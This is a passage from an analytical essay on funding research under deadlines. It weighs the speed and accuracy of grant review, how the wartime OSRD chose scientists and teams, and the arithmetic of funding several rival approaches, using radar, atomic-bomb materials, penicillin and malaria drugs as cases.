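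Both studies covered only projects that the NIH had funded, so they could not show how well reviewers spot bad ones. Some evidence comes from a 2009 US economic stimulus law, which gave the NIH $1.7 billion for projects that would normally have missed out on funding. Clancy reports that a normally funded project had a 7 percent chance of producing one of the most-cited 5 percent of papers, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus project.

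Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference. Those with the highest average scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery after Wang adjusted for their average score. The second result is relevant to Fast Grants, which looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Judging a conference paper is different from judging a proposal, but averaging scores takes no longer than looking for an enthusiastic reviewer, so a fast funder might as well use the average.

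One problem with review scores is that reviewers disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess applications from the same set of 25, and found no agreement about their quality. The NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. So the experiment tested whether reviewers could tell excellent proposals from good ones, not whether they could recognise poor ones, which Fang and colleagues say reviewers can generally do.

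Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but did not produce agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on the same research, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. This matters for speed because the panel meeting is the part of a review that takes months to schedule.

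*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, found more agreement. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose applicants included people the funders had turned down. Average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for "good". Assigning some reviewers to examine an application in depth reduced disagreement only slightly.

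More reviewers would help. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate, from the reliability that earlier studies found for individual reviewers, that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to meet the usual standard of reliability. But in one set of records that Wang cites, the average score predicted a funding board's decisions about as well with four reviewers as with more. Extra reviewers cost money but need not add delay, because they can all read at the same time.

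A funder can also learn from applicants' past work. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* examined 42,905 reviews and found that review scores barely predicted how much scientists went on to publish, and that their past publications and citations were the best predictors. Anyone can check a publication record in minutes. But relying on it will undervalue newcomers, and the number of papers a scientist publishes may have little to do with whether they solve a particular problem on time.

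Some funders have begun to use AI to shorten the first stage of review. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that an AI system ranked a Stanford funder's whole pool of applications in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. The system was as good as generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals the funder had gone on to support. This shows that it could imitate the funder's past choices, but not whether those choices were good. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.22, between language models' scores and experts' scores for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The study used medium-sized open models, and the strongest current models may do better. For now, such systems look most useful for sorting a large pool of applications so that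 people can read the promising ones first.

### When another month of review pays

A funder can work out how much another month of vetting would have to improve its choices to make up for the delay. For a team with a success rate of 1/24, as before, the required improvement is its chance of success if it starts now divided by its chance if it starts a month later.

| Months left | Chance if work starts now | Chance if it starts a month later | Improvement needed |
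|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 63.2% | 61.6% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 39.3% | 36.8% | 7% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 18.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 8.0% | 47% |

Improvement here means a higher chance that the funded project succeeds, given the same time to work. Suppose that 80 percent of the teams a funder would pick today could solve the problem and the rest never could. To be worthwhile, an extra month of review has to raise that share to 82 percent with 24 months left, or to 94 percent with six. If the extra month instead helps the funder find a faster team, that team has to be about 4 percent faster with 24 months left, or 20 percent faster with six.

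Research on peer review gives a rough idea of how much improvement is realistic. If a funder could afford half of the proposals that Fang and colleagues studied and chose at random, half of its choices would be in the more-cited half. Choosing by review score would raise that to 58 percent, a 16 percent improvement. If the less-cited projects were worthless, that improvement would justify up to about five months of review with 24 months left, but slightly less than one month with six left. If they were worth half as much as the others, the limits would fall to about two months with 24 months left and about ten days with six left.

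These limits apply to the total time review takes, compared with choosing at random among sound proposals. They suggest that a funder with two years left should still rank proposals, even though the rankings are poor. But three or four people can read and score a proposal within days, and the evidence supports using several reviewers much more than it supports waiting months for them to meet. The two-month limit may be too long or too short, because citations are only a proxy for the result the funder needs.

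A first check for serious flaws is worth much more than further checking. If half of the applications could never work and a week of reading removes them, the average chance of success among the remaining applications doubles. That easily justifies the week, even when only six months remain. Each further week of checking finds fewer bad proposals, while delays matter more as the deadline approaches. A funder can still take longer over a large or long-lasting grant, where a mistake would use up money that several other teams need.

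### Fairness and openness

In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic but oppose making quick, informal grants the normal way to fund science. They expect serious losses of transparency and equity and doubt that fast funding would make scientists more creative or efficient.

Fast Grants' record partly supports the worry about equity. Its founders had expected to help promising scientists outside the most famous universities. Although reviewers gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution, a large share of the money went to people at the top twenty universities. A fund that opens with little warning and decides within two days is also likely to favour scientists who hear about it early and already have a project ready.

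This objection is weaker in an emergency, because the people who suffer from delay may far outnumber the applicants who lose out, and a temporary fund has less influence than a permanent one over who gets to be a scientist. The objection gets stronger the longer the emergency lasts. Scientists who win one grant are more likely to win later ones, so a few rushed rounds can affect careers for years.

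A lack of transparency is harder to excuse, because a funder can decide in two days and publish its reasons, the recipients' names and their proposals' scores a month later. Fast Grants published a list of recipients but let them choose whether to appear on it, although publishing a complete list would not have delayed any grants.

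## Choosing who does the work

OSRD moved quickly, but it still looked for the strongest people in the country and gave them most of the money, with little regard for cost or fair distribution. It also used less experienced people, mostly inside large laboratories under strong leaders.

### Whom OSRD chose

The university survey of 1940 aimed from the start to find the strongest institutions and fields. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the agency's official history, describes how the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities. James Conant then wrote to the fifty best equipped for advanced research and asked them to list only the fields in which they were "exceptionally qualified". The resulting directory was ready by early August, about a month after the committee's first meeting. After Pearl Harbor, the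 agency also surveyed industrial laboratories, hoping to find contractors that could later manufacture what they developed.

When several institutions could do a job, OSRD preferred the one that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment and space. The rule was meant to save time, but it usually favoured quality too, because an institution with the right people and equipment had often worked on something similar. The University of Nebraska, for example, got a contract to prepare arsenic compounds for chemical warfare because a member of its faculty had done the leading recent American work on them.

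By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research involved 78 percent of the physicists and 52 percent of the chemists whom a standard biographical directory ranked among the country's top. Baxter says that the shortage of scientists, not of money, limited what the agency could do, and that "one outstanding man will succeed where ten mediocrities will simply fumble". He offers no measurements to support this.

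The spending was very uneven. Gross and Sampat calculate these shares from the agency's contract records.

| Recipients | Share of OSRD research spending |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 23.1% |
| California Institute of Technology | 16.6% |
| Ten largest university contractors | 61.5% |
| Ten largest company contractors | 12.5% |

Ten states received about 90 percent of the money (94 percent in the weapons branch and 89 percent in the medical branch). Nearly all the money that went to MIT and the California Institute of Technology paid for one large laboratory at each, and the two laboratories together used more than a third of OSRD's research budget. Their staff came from all over the country, so the work was less exclusive than these figures suggest. It is hard to say how far OSRD favoured the leading states without knowing how many of the country's scientists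 already worked there.

OSRD was much more willing to compromise on experience with the particular problem. Baxter says most of the academic scientists worked on subjects they had known little or nothing about. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, recalled that his heart sank when Conant asked him to work on explosives. Within a year he developed a manufacturing process that saved the government more than $100 million. Bachmann is a hand-picked success, but his case shows that an able newcomer may be the weaker choice for only a few months.

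Germany and Japan made much less use of their scientists. Germany expected a short war and drafted thousands of scientists. It released several thousand to laboratories in 1943, but Baxter thinks this was too late to have much effect. Japan's army and navy left most academic scientists out of war research and gave the rest small individual grants. These are two of the few documented crisis programmes that did badly. But Baxter was writing for the winning side, and both countries had other handicaps, including bitter rivalry between Japan's army and navy.

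### Beginners at the Radiation Laboratory

MIT's Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, developed microwave radar. It started work in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people by 1945, doubling about every seven or eight months. Not all of the staff were scientists, but the scientists included professors, industrial engineers, students and recent graduates. The director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester. By the end of the war, 69 academic institutions had people on the staff, and only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee.

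The work suited beginners for several reasons. At the laboratory's first group meeting, the scientists divided a radar set into seven components, such as antennas and receivers, and assigned an eighth group to fit them together. A new graduate could therefore improve a receiver without understanding the whole set. Within two months the staff were testing complete sets from the roofs of MIT buildings, so they would soon notice a bad component. The laboratory eventually worked on more than 100 different radar systems, which gave later recruits projects of their own.

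The hardest scientific problem had also been solved before most of the beginners arrived. In 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which generated microwaves powerful enough for radar. Gross and Sampat describe much of the work that followed as applying and refining a known technique. Beginners might have been much less useful if the laboratory had still needed to find it.

As the Rad Lab grew, some people thought it was too big and suggested dividing its work among several universities. OSRD refused because it expected a split to make the laboratory less efficient and to cause problems with security and coordination. It did move research on jamming enemy radar, which had its own aims and needed different staff, to a separate laboratory at Harvard that grew to about 800 people. OSRD's chemists had tried for months to keep researchers at their home universities, but as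 the work grew, bringing everyone together often enough became too difficult, and they set up central laboratories as well.

The Rad Lab took in large numbers of beginners and still produced useful equipment quickly. Nobody measured how much the beginners contributed, or what a smaller and more experienced staff would have achieved.

### The uranium committee and the report in the safe

The early American work on an atomic bomb had a weaker leader. In October 1939 President Roosevelt appointed Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, to head a committee on uranium. In early 1940 the committee recommended funding limited research. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the pace seemed too leisurely to scientists, especially Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory at Berkeley.

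In a well-known story, Briggs delayed the project further by locking up a report from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. *The S-1 Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) tells it from the point of view of the physicist Mark Oliphant, who flew to the United States in late August 1941 because the British had heard nothing back. Oliphant found that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his committee. He complained to Lawrence, and his message eventually reached Vannevar Bush.

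Briggs may well have kept the report in his safe, but Bush got the findings anyway. According to Atomic Archive, Bush and Conant received a draft of the report from their own office in London in mid-July, about six weeks before Oliphant's trip. They began strengthening the committee and asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the British conclusions. Briggs may therefore have kept the findings from the committee's members, but that cannot explain much of the delay at the top.

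Other people had hesitated too. Bush and his colleagues worried that uranium research would produce a source of power but no weapon. Two reviews by the National Academy, in May and July 1941, did little to ease that worry, and the May review said a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. That September, Conant told other scientists that he had wanted to shelve the project until after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). Briggs himself had asked for three times as much money after an earlier review recommended a stronger effort.

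The best evidence that Briggs's leadership slowed the work comes from 1941. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, and money soon followed for plutonium research at Berkeley and for an instrument at the University of Minnesota that could separate uranium isotopes. The scientific case had changed little, so it seems the committee had lacked someone to press for these decisions. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that in December OSRD kept Briggs as chairman but made Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey heads of the main research programmes.

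Nobody can say how many months an earlier change would have saved, but they might have mattered. The scientists had feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb test in July 1945. A weak leader can slow a project more than a weak researcher can, because the leader can delay every part that needs their approval. Bush's solution was quick because he didn't have to remove Briggs before putting strong people beside and beneath him.

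### When a weaker team helps

A weaker team adds to a programme when its work is worth more than the help it takes from stronger people. Suppose it works at relative speed q and uses up a share s of the stronger team's time in supervision and checking. The combined success rate is then

r_s × (1 − s + q)

so the weaker team helps only if q is greater than s. With 24 months left and a success rate of 1/24, the stronger team has a 63 percent chance on its own. Adding a weaker team that is two-thirds as fast and takes a fifth of the stronger team's time raises this to 77 percent. If the weaker team takes four-fifths of that time, the chance falls to 58 percent, even though more people are working on the problem.

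The same calculation shows how one good leader can make use of many beginners. Suppose each beginner works at a third of the leader's speed.

| Beginners supervised | Combined output if each takes 10% of the leader's time | Combined output if each takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | not possible |
| 10 | 3.3 | not possible |

A leader supervising ten beginners has no time left for research or for an eleventh beginner, but the group still produces more than three times as much as the leader would alone. At this rate, the Rad Lab's first 20 scientists could have supervised about 200 people, so the laboratory could have reached nearly 4,000 only if many of its recruits learned to lead others. A funder planning such fast growth should therefore choose some early recruits for their ability to supervise.

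Supervision takes less time when the work is *divisible*, meaning that people can do parts of it separately. OSRD's search for malaria drugs was divisible because one laboratory could test a compound without waiting for another. A slow laboratory still got through some of the list. But even divisible work can depend on a scarce input. When penicillin was scarce, OSRD had the trials run by recognised experts, who could learn more from each dose than less skilled physicians could. It brought in more physicians as production grew.

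Weaker teams are also more useful when their work is *checkable*, meaning that testing a result takes others far less work than producing it. Suppose a strong team would need six months to find a solution, while a weaker team proposes one solution a month, and one in six of them works. If the strong team can test each proposal in three days, it will spend 18 days on average before it finds one that works, and can do other research in the meantime. If each test takes a month, it will spend six months on average, so it saves no time by relying on the weaker team.

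The people who check the work have to be competent. Military staff who tested OSRD's devices without expert help often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, and the agency started sending scientists into the field with its equipment. A funder that saves experts' time by using weaker teams may have to spend some of that time on checking the results.

Weaker teams do least harm when a programme needs one good answer and can discard the rest. In October 1940 the US Navy wanted a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in airmen's breathing equipment. After several days' thought, the chemist Linus Pauling realised that oxygen's magnetic properties distinguish it from other common gases, and his instrument was a success. If ten less able chemists had submitted poor designs, the Navy would have lost only the time it took to reject them.

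### When one weak part spoils the whole

The arithmetic is different when every part has to work. If a device has ten parts and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the device has a 60 percent chance. If a weaker team makes one of the parts and that part has only a 50 percent chance of working, the device's chance drops to 32 percent.

The proximity fuze, which OSRD developed to explode a shell near its target, needed every part to work. Bush explains in his foreword to Baxter that it required a radio set small enough to fit in a shell. The glass tubes and wiring had to survive the shock of firing and then detect an aircraft, so excellent wiring would have been useless if the tubes broke.

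Strong people also add more to such a project when their colleagues are strong. Raising one part's chance of working from 50 to 95 percent adds 28 percentage points to the device's chance if the other nine parts are each at 95 percent, but only 6 points if they are each at 80 percent. This is a reason to put the best people together on closely connected work and give weaker teams the separate tasks. OSRD did roughly that when it concentrated radar at MIT and the design of the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, while more than 100 companies and institutions contributed compounds to the malaria programme.

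Testing parts separately can make a project whose parts depend on one another safer to give to weaker teams. If a part has a 50 percent chance of working, but the team can test it before assembly and make another if it fails, a failure uses up time and materials without ruining the device. This approach doesn't work when a fault appears only after all the parts are together, or when there is no time to make a replacement.

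Adding people can also delay a project that is already late. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made this point about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), and it became known as Brooks's law. New staff take time to learn the project, experienced staff have to stop work to teach them, and everyone has more people to coordinate with. A group of five has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk, while a group of seven has 21.

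Suppose a group of five adds two newcomers. For the first two months, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. After that, each newcomer works at two-thirds of the normal speed. A project with 12 months left would now finish in about 10, but one with two months left would finish more than a week late. The newcomers speed up the project only if more than three and a half months of work remained when they joined, and extra coordination would raise that threshold.

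The Rad Lab grew throughout the war without obviously suffering from this problem. It started hiring early, and many of its recruits could join new projects instead of late ones. A funder with a hard deadline should bring in beginners at the start. In the final months, extra money is more likely to help if it is spent on buying equipment, relieving the existing staff of other duties or bringing back someone who already knows the project.

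### Getting strong people sooner

Before settling for a weaker team, a funder should find out why the stronger one is unavailable. The researchers or their employer may be unwilling, there may be a dispute over who will own the results, or a government may have other plans for the researchers. OSRD had a way of dealing with each of these problems.

The quickest way to choose researchers was to ask people directly. Bush recruited the first members of his committee by telephone. Conant asked only whether the plan was real and whether Bush would be in charge. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the university later founded to work on air defence, the Rad Lab's organisers signed up its core staff at a physics conference at MIT in autumn 1940. OSRD's medical branch normally waited for proposals, but it approached suitable researchers itself when nobody applied to work on a problem. Direct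 recruitment takes days, but recruiters can approach only people they have heard of. The committee found many of its early staff through its members' personal contacts.

Sometimes the researcher is willing but the employer objects. OSRD's generous overhead payments were meant for this case, and they can be good value. In the earlier example, starting the stronger team a month sooner was worth about $1.9 million to a funder who valued the result at $100 million. If the team costs $100,000 a month and works for 19 months, overhead comes to $950,000 at OSRD's university rate of 50 percent and $1.9 million at its company rate of 100 percent. So the university rate is worth paying if it brings the team in a little over two weeks sooner, and the company rate is worth paying if it brings the team in a full month sooner.

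OSRD could also reduce what the employer lost by letting scientists do their war research in their own laboratories. This was its original plan, and it appealed both to the scientists and to university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together. It also saved the time needed to move people, but it was unsuitable for work that needed a central laboratory.

The companies that refused OSRD's first patent terms worried that they could put their best people on a government problem and then be barred from using the resulting inventions, while the government licensed them to competitors. Some of those inventions might have been small changes to things the companies had already developed with their own money. The revised clause met this objection, but the public gave up some of what OSRD had wanted, because the government could use the inventions freely only for national defence rather than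 for any purpose. A funder that expects to need companies would do well to agree on patent terms with them before it is in a hurry.

OSRD also had to keep the people it recruited. One of its offices handled requests to exempt scientists, including those who worked for its contractors, from the military draft. When Congress was late approving money in July 1941, MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries for the Rad Lab's most important staff. John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed another half million. Without these guarantees, the laboratory could have lost staff during a short gap in funding, and replacing them would have taken months.

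The wartime record does not show how much each of these methods contributed. Many scientists had friends or relatives in the armed forces and wanted to help, and companies had patriotic reasons to take part. A funder whose deadline is less obvious to others will probably have to offer more.

### The price of concentration

Universities that released their scientists had to search the country for replacements, which Baxter calls a real sacrifice. The scientists learned quickly, but their work was often narrow and usually outside their chosen field. Gross and Sampat list the harm a crisis does to other fields of research as an open question. A funder that hires the best people away from related work may delay something else it needs.

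OSRD's leaders expected criticism for concentrating the money, and Senator Kilgore charged that they had shut out useful ideas. His charge is difficult to test because there is little record of what the excluded scientists could have done, but it is at least plausible, given how much the agency relied on personal contacts. A funder can cheaply reduce the risk of missing useful ideas by asking hundreds of institutions what they have to offer, as OSRD did in 1940, even if it ends up choosing only a few.

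Concentration also has effects that outlast the emergency. Companies that worked for OSRD left the war with patents and expertise that gave them an advantage over competitors, although Gross and Sampat call the evidence for this anecdotal. The lasting rise in invention around OSRD's main research sites benefited those places, but other regions did not get the same start. A funder may reasonably accept these effects under a hard deadline, but it has less excuse to keep favouring the same institutions afterwards.

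Concentrating money and decisions also makes a funder depend more on a few leaders, so it needs to notice sooner when one of them is holding up the work. Scientists who wanted government money for uranium research had to go through Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, and had few alternatives when he was slow. A funder can protect itself by letting researchers appeal to someone else, as Lawrence did when he took his complaints to Bush.

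## Funding several approaches at once

*Parallel funding* means paying for several approaches to a problem at once and later dropping most of them. It makes a funder less dependent on any one idea. It usually costs more than trying the approaches in turn, but the funder doesn't lose months before a deadline if its first choice turns out to be wrong.

### Choosing after a cheap test

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied the US Air Force's development programmes, criticised attempts to specify a whole weapon before development began. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, by one of those economists, Richard Nelson (1959), proposed starting several designs while the work was still cheap and choosing between them when early results came in. Nelson published the argument in 1961 with an example that Scherer recounts.

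The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes a poor design only if it has no good one.

| Prototypes built at once | Average cost | Average time | Chance of finishing in 40 months |
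|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 40% |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 64% |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 78% |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | 87% |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | 92% |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million later, because the Air Force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. The third costs slightly more than it saves. Nelson assumed that each month saved was worth $1 million, which made three prototypes the best number. At $3 million a month, four would be best.

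The case for parallel funding is stronger under a hard deadline. If the fighter would be useless after 40 months, building three prototypes instead of one nearly doubles the chance of having it in time and adds less than $1 million to the average cost. But even a hundred prototypes would not produce a fighter in 39 months, because parallel funding saves the time lost on wrong choices but doesn't speed up work on the right one.

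Scherer's main criticism is that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three in turn, starting the next only when the last proves poor, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the average time rises to 65.7 months. Combining parallel and sequential attempts often works well. For a problem with many possible approaches, each with a 1 percent chance of success, Scherer found that spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than trying everything at once. A third or fourth round added little. The second round raised the average time from 1 year to 1.4 years, so the deadline has to allow for it.

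*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers concluded that funding more than three or four approaches added little. That is reasonable when each approach has a fair chance of success. But in one of Scherer's examples, where each approach had a 1 percent chance and there was time for only one round, the best number to fund was 108.

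### When approaches fail together

If n approaches each have a chance p of success and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail. Five approaches with a 20 percent chance each have a 67 percent chance between them.

Approaches to the same problem often share an assumption, and if it is false they all fail. Suppose there is an even chance that a class of approaches is impossible, and that each has a 40 percent chance of working if it is not. Each approach then has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five works is only 46 percent.

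| Number of approaches | Chance of success, unrelated failures | Chance of success, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 49.7% |

The funder's chance of success stays below 50 percent however many approaches of this class it supports, and a sixth adds only 1.6 percentage points. A weak proposal can still be worth funding if it is unrelated to the others. One with just a 10 percent chance of success adds 5.4 points, because it can succeed in the 54 percent of cases where the other five fail.

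A funder that ranks proposals purely on merit will choose the sixth approach over the unrelated one, because reviewers would be right to score its 20 percent chance higher. After choosing the first few proposals, the funder should ask reviewers how likely each remaining proposal is to work if all the chosen ones fail. In this example, that chance is 3 percent for the sixth approach and 10 percent for the unrelated one.

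The advantage disappears if the shared assumption is fairly safe. If the chance that the whole class is impossible is one in ten, and each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, the sixth adds 5.7 percentage points and the unrelated one adds 3.6. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, but a funder can ask each team what would have to be true for its approach to work and compare the answers. Scherer warns that one organisation running several projects may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them.

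### Five ways to make material for a bomb

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor could make from ordinary uranium. By May 1942 OSRD was supporting five methods of producing these materials. Three separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, using centrifuges, diffusion of a gas through a barrier, or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite and the other heavy water. The US Department of Energy (2010) counts four methods because it treats the reactors as one.

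James Conant told Vannevar Bush that all five methods of making fissile material for the atomic bomb looked equally promising, but that unforeseeable delays might make some take six months or a year longer than others. Dropping some of them, he said, might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The heads of the research programmes proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any would work on a large scale. This was *at-risk spending*, which means paying for a later stage before knowing from the earlier one whether it will be needed.

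General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took over the project in September 1942, wanted the choice made by the end of the year. In November his committee cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking the test model. It approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the graphite reactor without waiting for pilot plants.

By the summer of 1944, neither of the project's methods of separating uranium was producing enough, and the first plutonium from a reactor had turned out to be unsuitable for the main bomb design, a gun that fired one piece of material into another. Lenfle shows that the managers solved these problems by doing things that Nelson's model leaves out. They brought back thermal diffusion, a separation method that they had rejected at the start but the Navy had kept working on. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory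 at Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. By April 1945 uranium was passing through the thermal, gaseous and electromagnetic plants in turn, so methods once treated as alternatives had become steps in one process. Oppenheimer also moved most of his laboratory onto implosion, a different bomb design that a small group had been studying as a backup.

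The story supports Conant's argument that early forecasts were a poor basis for choosing. In 1941 the British MAUD Committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, but the gaseous diffusion plant did not start production until January 1945. With hindsight, plutonium alone would have been enough, since the bomb tested in July 1945 used it. But in late 1942 DuPont, the company Groves wanted to build the plutonium plant, thought there was little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945.

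Uranium and plutonium made a good pair because their difficulties were different. Scientists knew uranium-235 fairly well but found it very hard to separate, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. Every method shared other risks. In October 1942 the scientists told Groves that their estimate of how much material a bomb needed might be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true amount had been ten times larger, all five methods might have been too slow.

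Nelson later used the bomb project to illustrate his argument, but much of its spending went beyond his advice. OSRD's fission contracts cost about $19 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $2.2 billion the project had spent by the end of the war. Pursuing several methods in the laboratory was cheap, but building full-scale plants for three of them made sense only because officials valued time so highly.

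### Two ways to make penicillin

Researchers could increase the supply of penicillin either by growing more of the mould that produces it or by making the drug chemically. The problem with natural penicillin was production. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling, raised the yield tenfold, and companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of flasks. Chemists working on the synthetic version, some of whom had promised results within months, first had to work out the structure of the molecule, which they did not establish until 1945.

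Output of natural penicillin grew very quickly. Gross and Sampat put it at 425 million units in December 1943, 117.5 billion a month by June 1944 and almost 650 billion a month by June 1945. The December figure probably belongs to the middle of 1943. TIME's *Science* column reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which implies about 400 million in May 1943. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* gives totals of 21 billion units for 1943, 1,663 billion for 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion for 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough for 21,000 people in 1943 and nearly 1.7 million in 1944.

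The backup may have slowed the approach that worked, because a company that built a fermentation plant could lose its investment if chemists found a cheaper way to make the drug. Gross and Sampat say that this risk "allegedly slowed investment", and the American Chemical Society also mentions the worry. Neither estimates the delay, and about twenty companies did join the production programme. But even a short delay would have mattered. Output that rises 250-fold in a year grows by nearly 60 percent a month, so starting one month later would have meant more than a third less penicillin on any given date.

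A funder can support a rival approach without scaring off investors in the existing one by agreeing to cover their losses if the rival wins. The wartime government did this only in part. According to a source cited in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983), thirteen companies paid for their own penicillin plants, the government paid the full cost for four others, and two shared the cost with it.

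Chemists trying to synthesize penicillin also needed the natural drug for their experiments and had trouble getting enough of it, so the two approaches were less independent than they looked. Still, searching for a synthetic drug was probably reasonable in 1941, when nobody knew whether the mould could produce enough penicillin for an army. The chemistry also helped produce useful new penicillins in the 1950s.

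### The malaria search

American troops had relied on quinine to treat malaria, but Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of the supply. OSRD's medical committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A search on this scale can make sense even when each compound is very unlikely to work. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working and they failed for unrelated reasons, testing 14,000 would give a 75 percent chance of finding at least one good drug.

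The search found chloroquine, but too late for the war. Atabrine protected the troops instead. A German company had developed it before the war, and American companies already made it. Soldiers disliked it because it discoloured their skin and upset their stomachs, and many believed it made them impotent. The committee paid for research into whether these effects came from the drug itself or from the American manufacturing process. In 1943 researchers judged atabrine safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it. By 1944 malaria had fallen sharply.

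Laboratories could test thousands of compounds at once, but any promising one still had to go through animal tests, human trials, field trials and manufacturing, in that order. Atabrine had already completed much of this process. A funder with a hard deadline should therefore include among its approaches work to fix the faults of the best existing option, even if everyone hopes to replace that option.

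The search for a better drug was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody in 1942 knew how long the war would last. The funder was insuring itself against a longer war and the possibility that atabrine would prove unsafe.

### Why radar was different

OSRD concentrated on improving radar step by step. Once the British had supplied the magnetron, the Rad Lab knew the basic approach would work and could use each radar set to learn how to build a better one.

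Learning of this kind strengthens the case for trying approaches in turn. Suppose the first version of a device has a 20 percent chance of meeting the requirement, and each failure teaches the team enough to raise the next version's chance by 20 percentage points. Three versions built in turn have an 81 percent chance of at least one success, while three built at once have a 49 percent chance. If there is time for only one round, the funder should fund all three at once, because a single version would have only a 20 percent chance.

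Gross and Sampat suggest that funding rival approaches may have been most important where speed mattered and nobody knew which solution would work. Speed mattered just as much for radar, but the uncertainty was smaller, so radar does not contradict the case for parallel funding.

### Paying in stages

Parallel funding quickly becomes expensive if every approach continues to the end. Lenfle describes how two of Nelson's colleagues at RAND, Burton Klein and William Meckling, contrasted "Mr. Optimizer", who looks for the best design at the start, with "Mr. Skeptic", who commits money in stages and reviews what he has learned before each one.

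Suppose five unrelated approaches each have a 20 percent chance of working. The first stage costs $1 million per approach, and finishing each one costs another $20 million. Finishing all five costs $105 million in total and gives a 67 percent chance of success. Now suppose an early test passes 90 percent of the approaches that would work and 30 percent of those that wouldn't. If the funder finishes only those that pass, the chance of success is 63 percent and the average cost is $47 million. For an average of about $105 million, it could start eleven approaches and have an 89 percent chance of success, if it could find that many unrelated ones.

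The test has to be good at recognising approaches that will work. If it passes only half of them, the chance of success with five approaches falls to 41 percent. Letting a bad approach continue costs $20 million in this example, but rejecting a good one may mean losing the whole result. This is a reason to make the first test lenient when the result is very valuable. Teams should also keep working while the funder reviews them, or each review will use up some of the time before the deadline.

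Abernathy and Rosenbloom, in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe continuing with two or more approaches until the manager can make a clear choice. How long to wait depends on what each approach still adds. A backup adds

(chance that all the others fail) × (chance that the backup works if they do)

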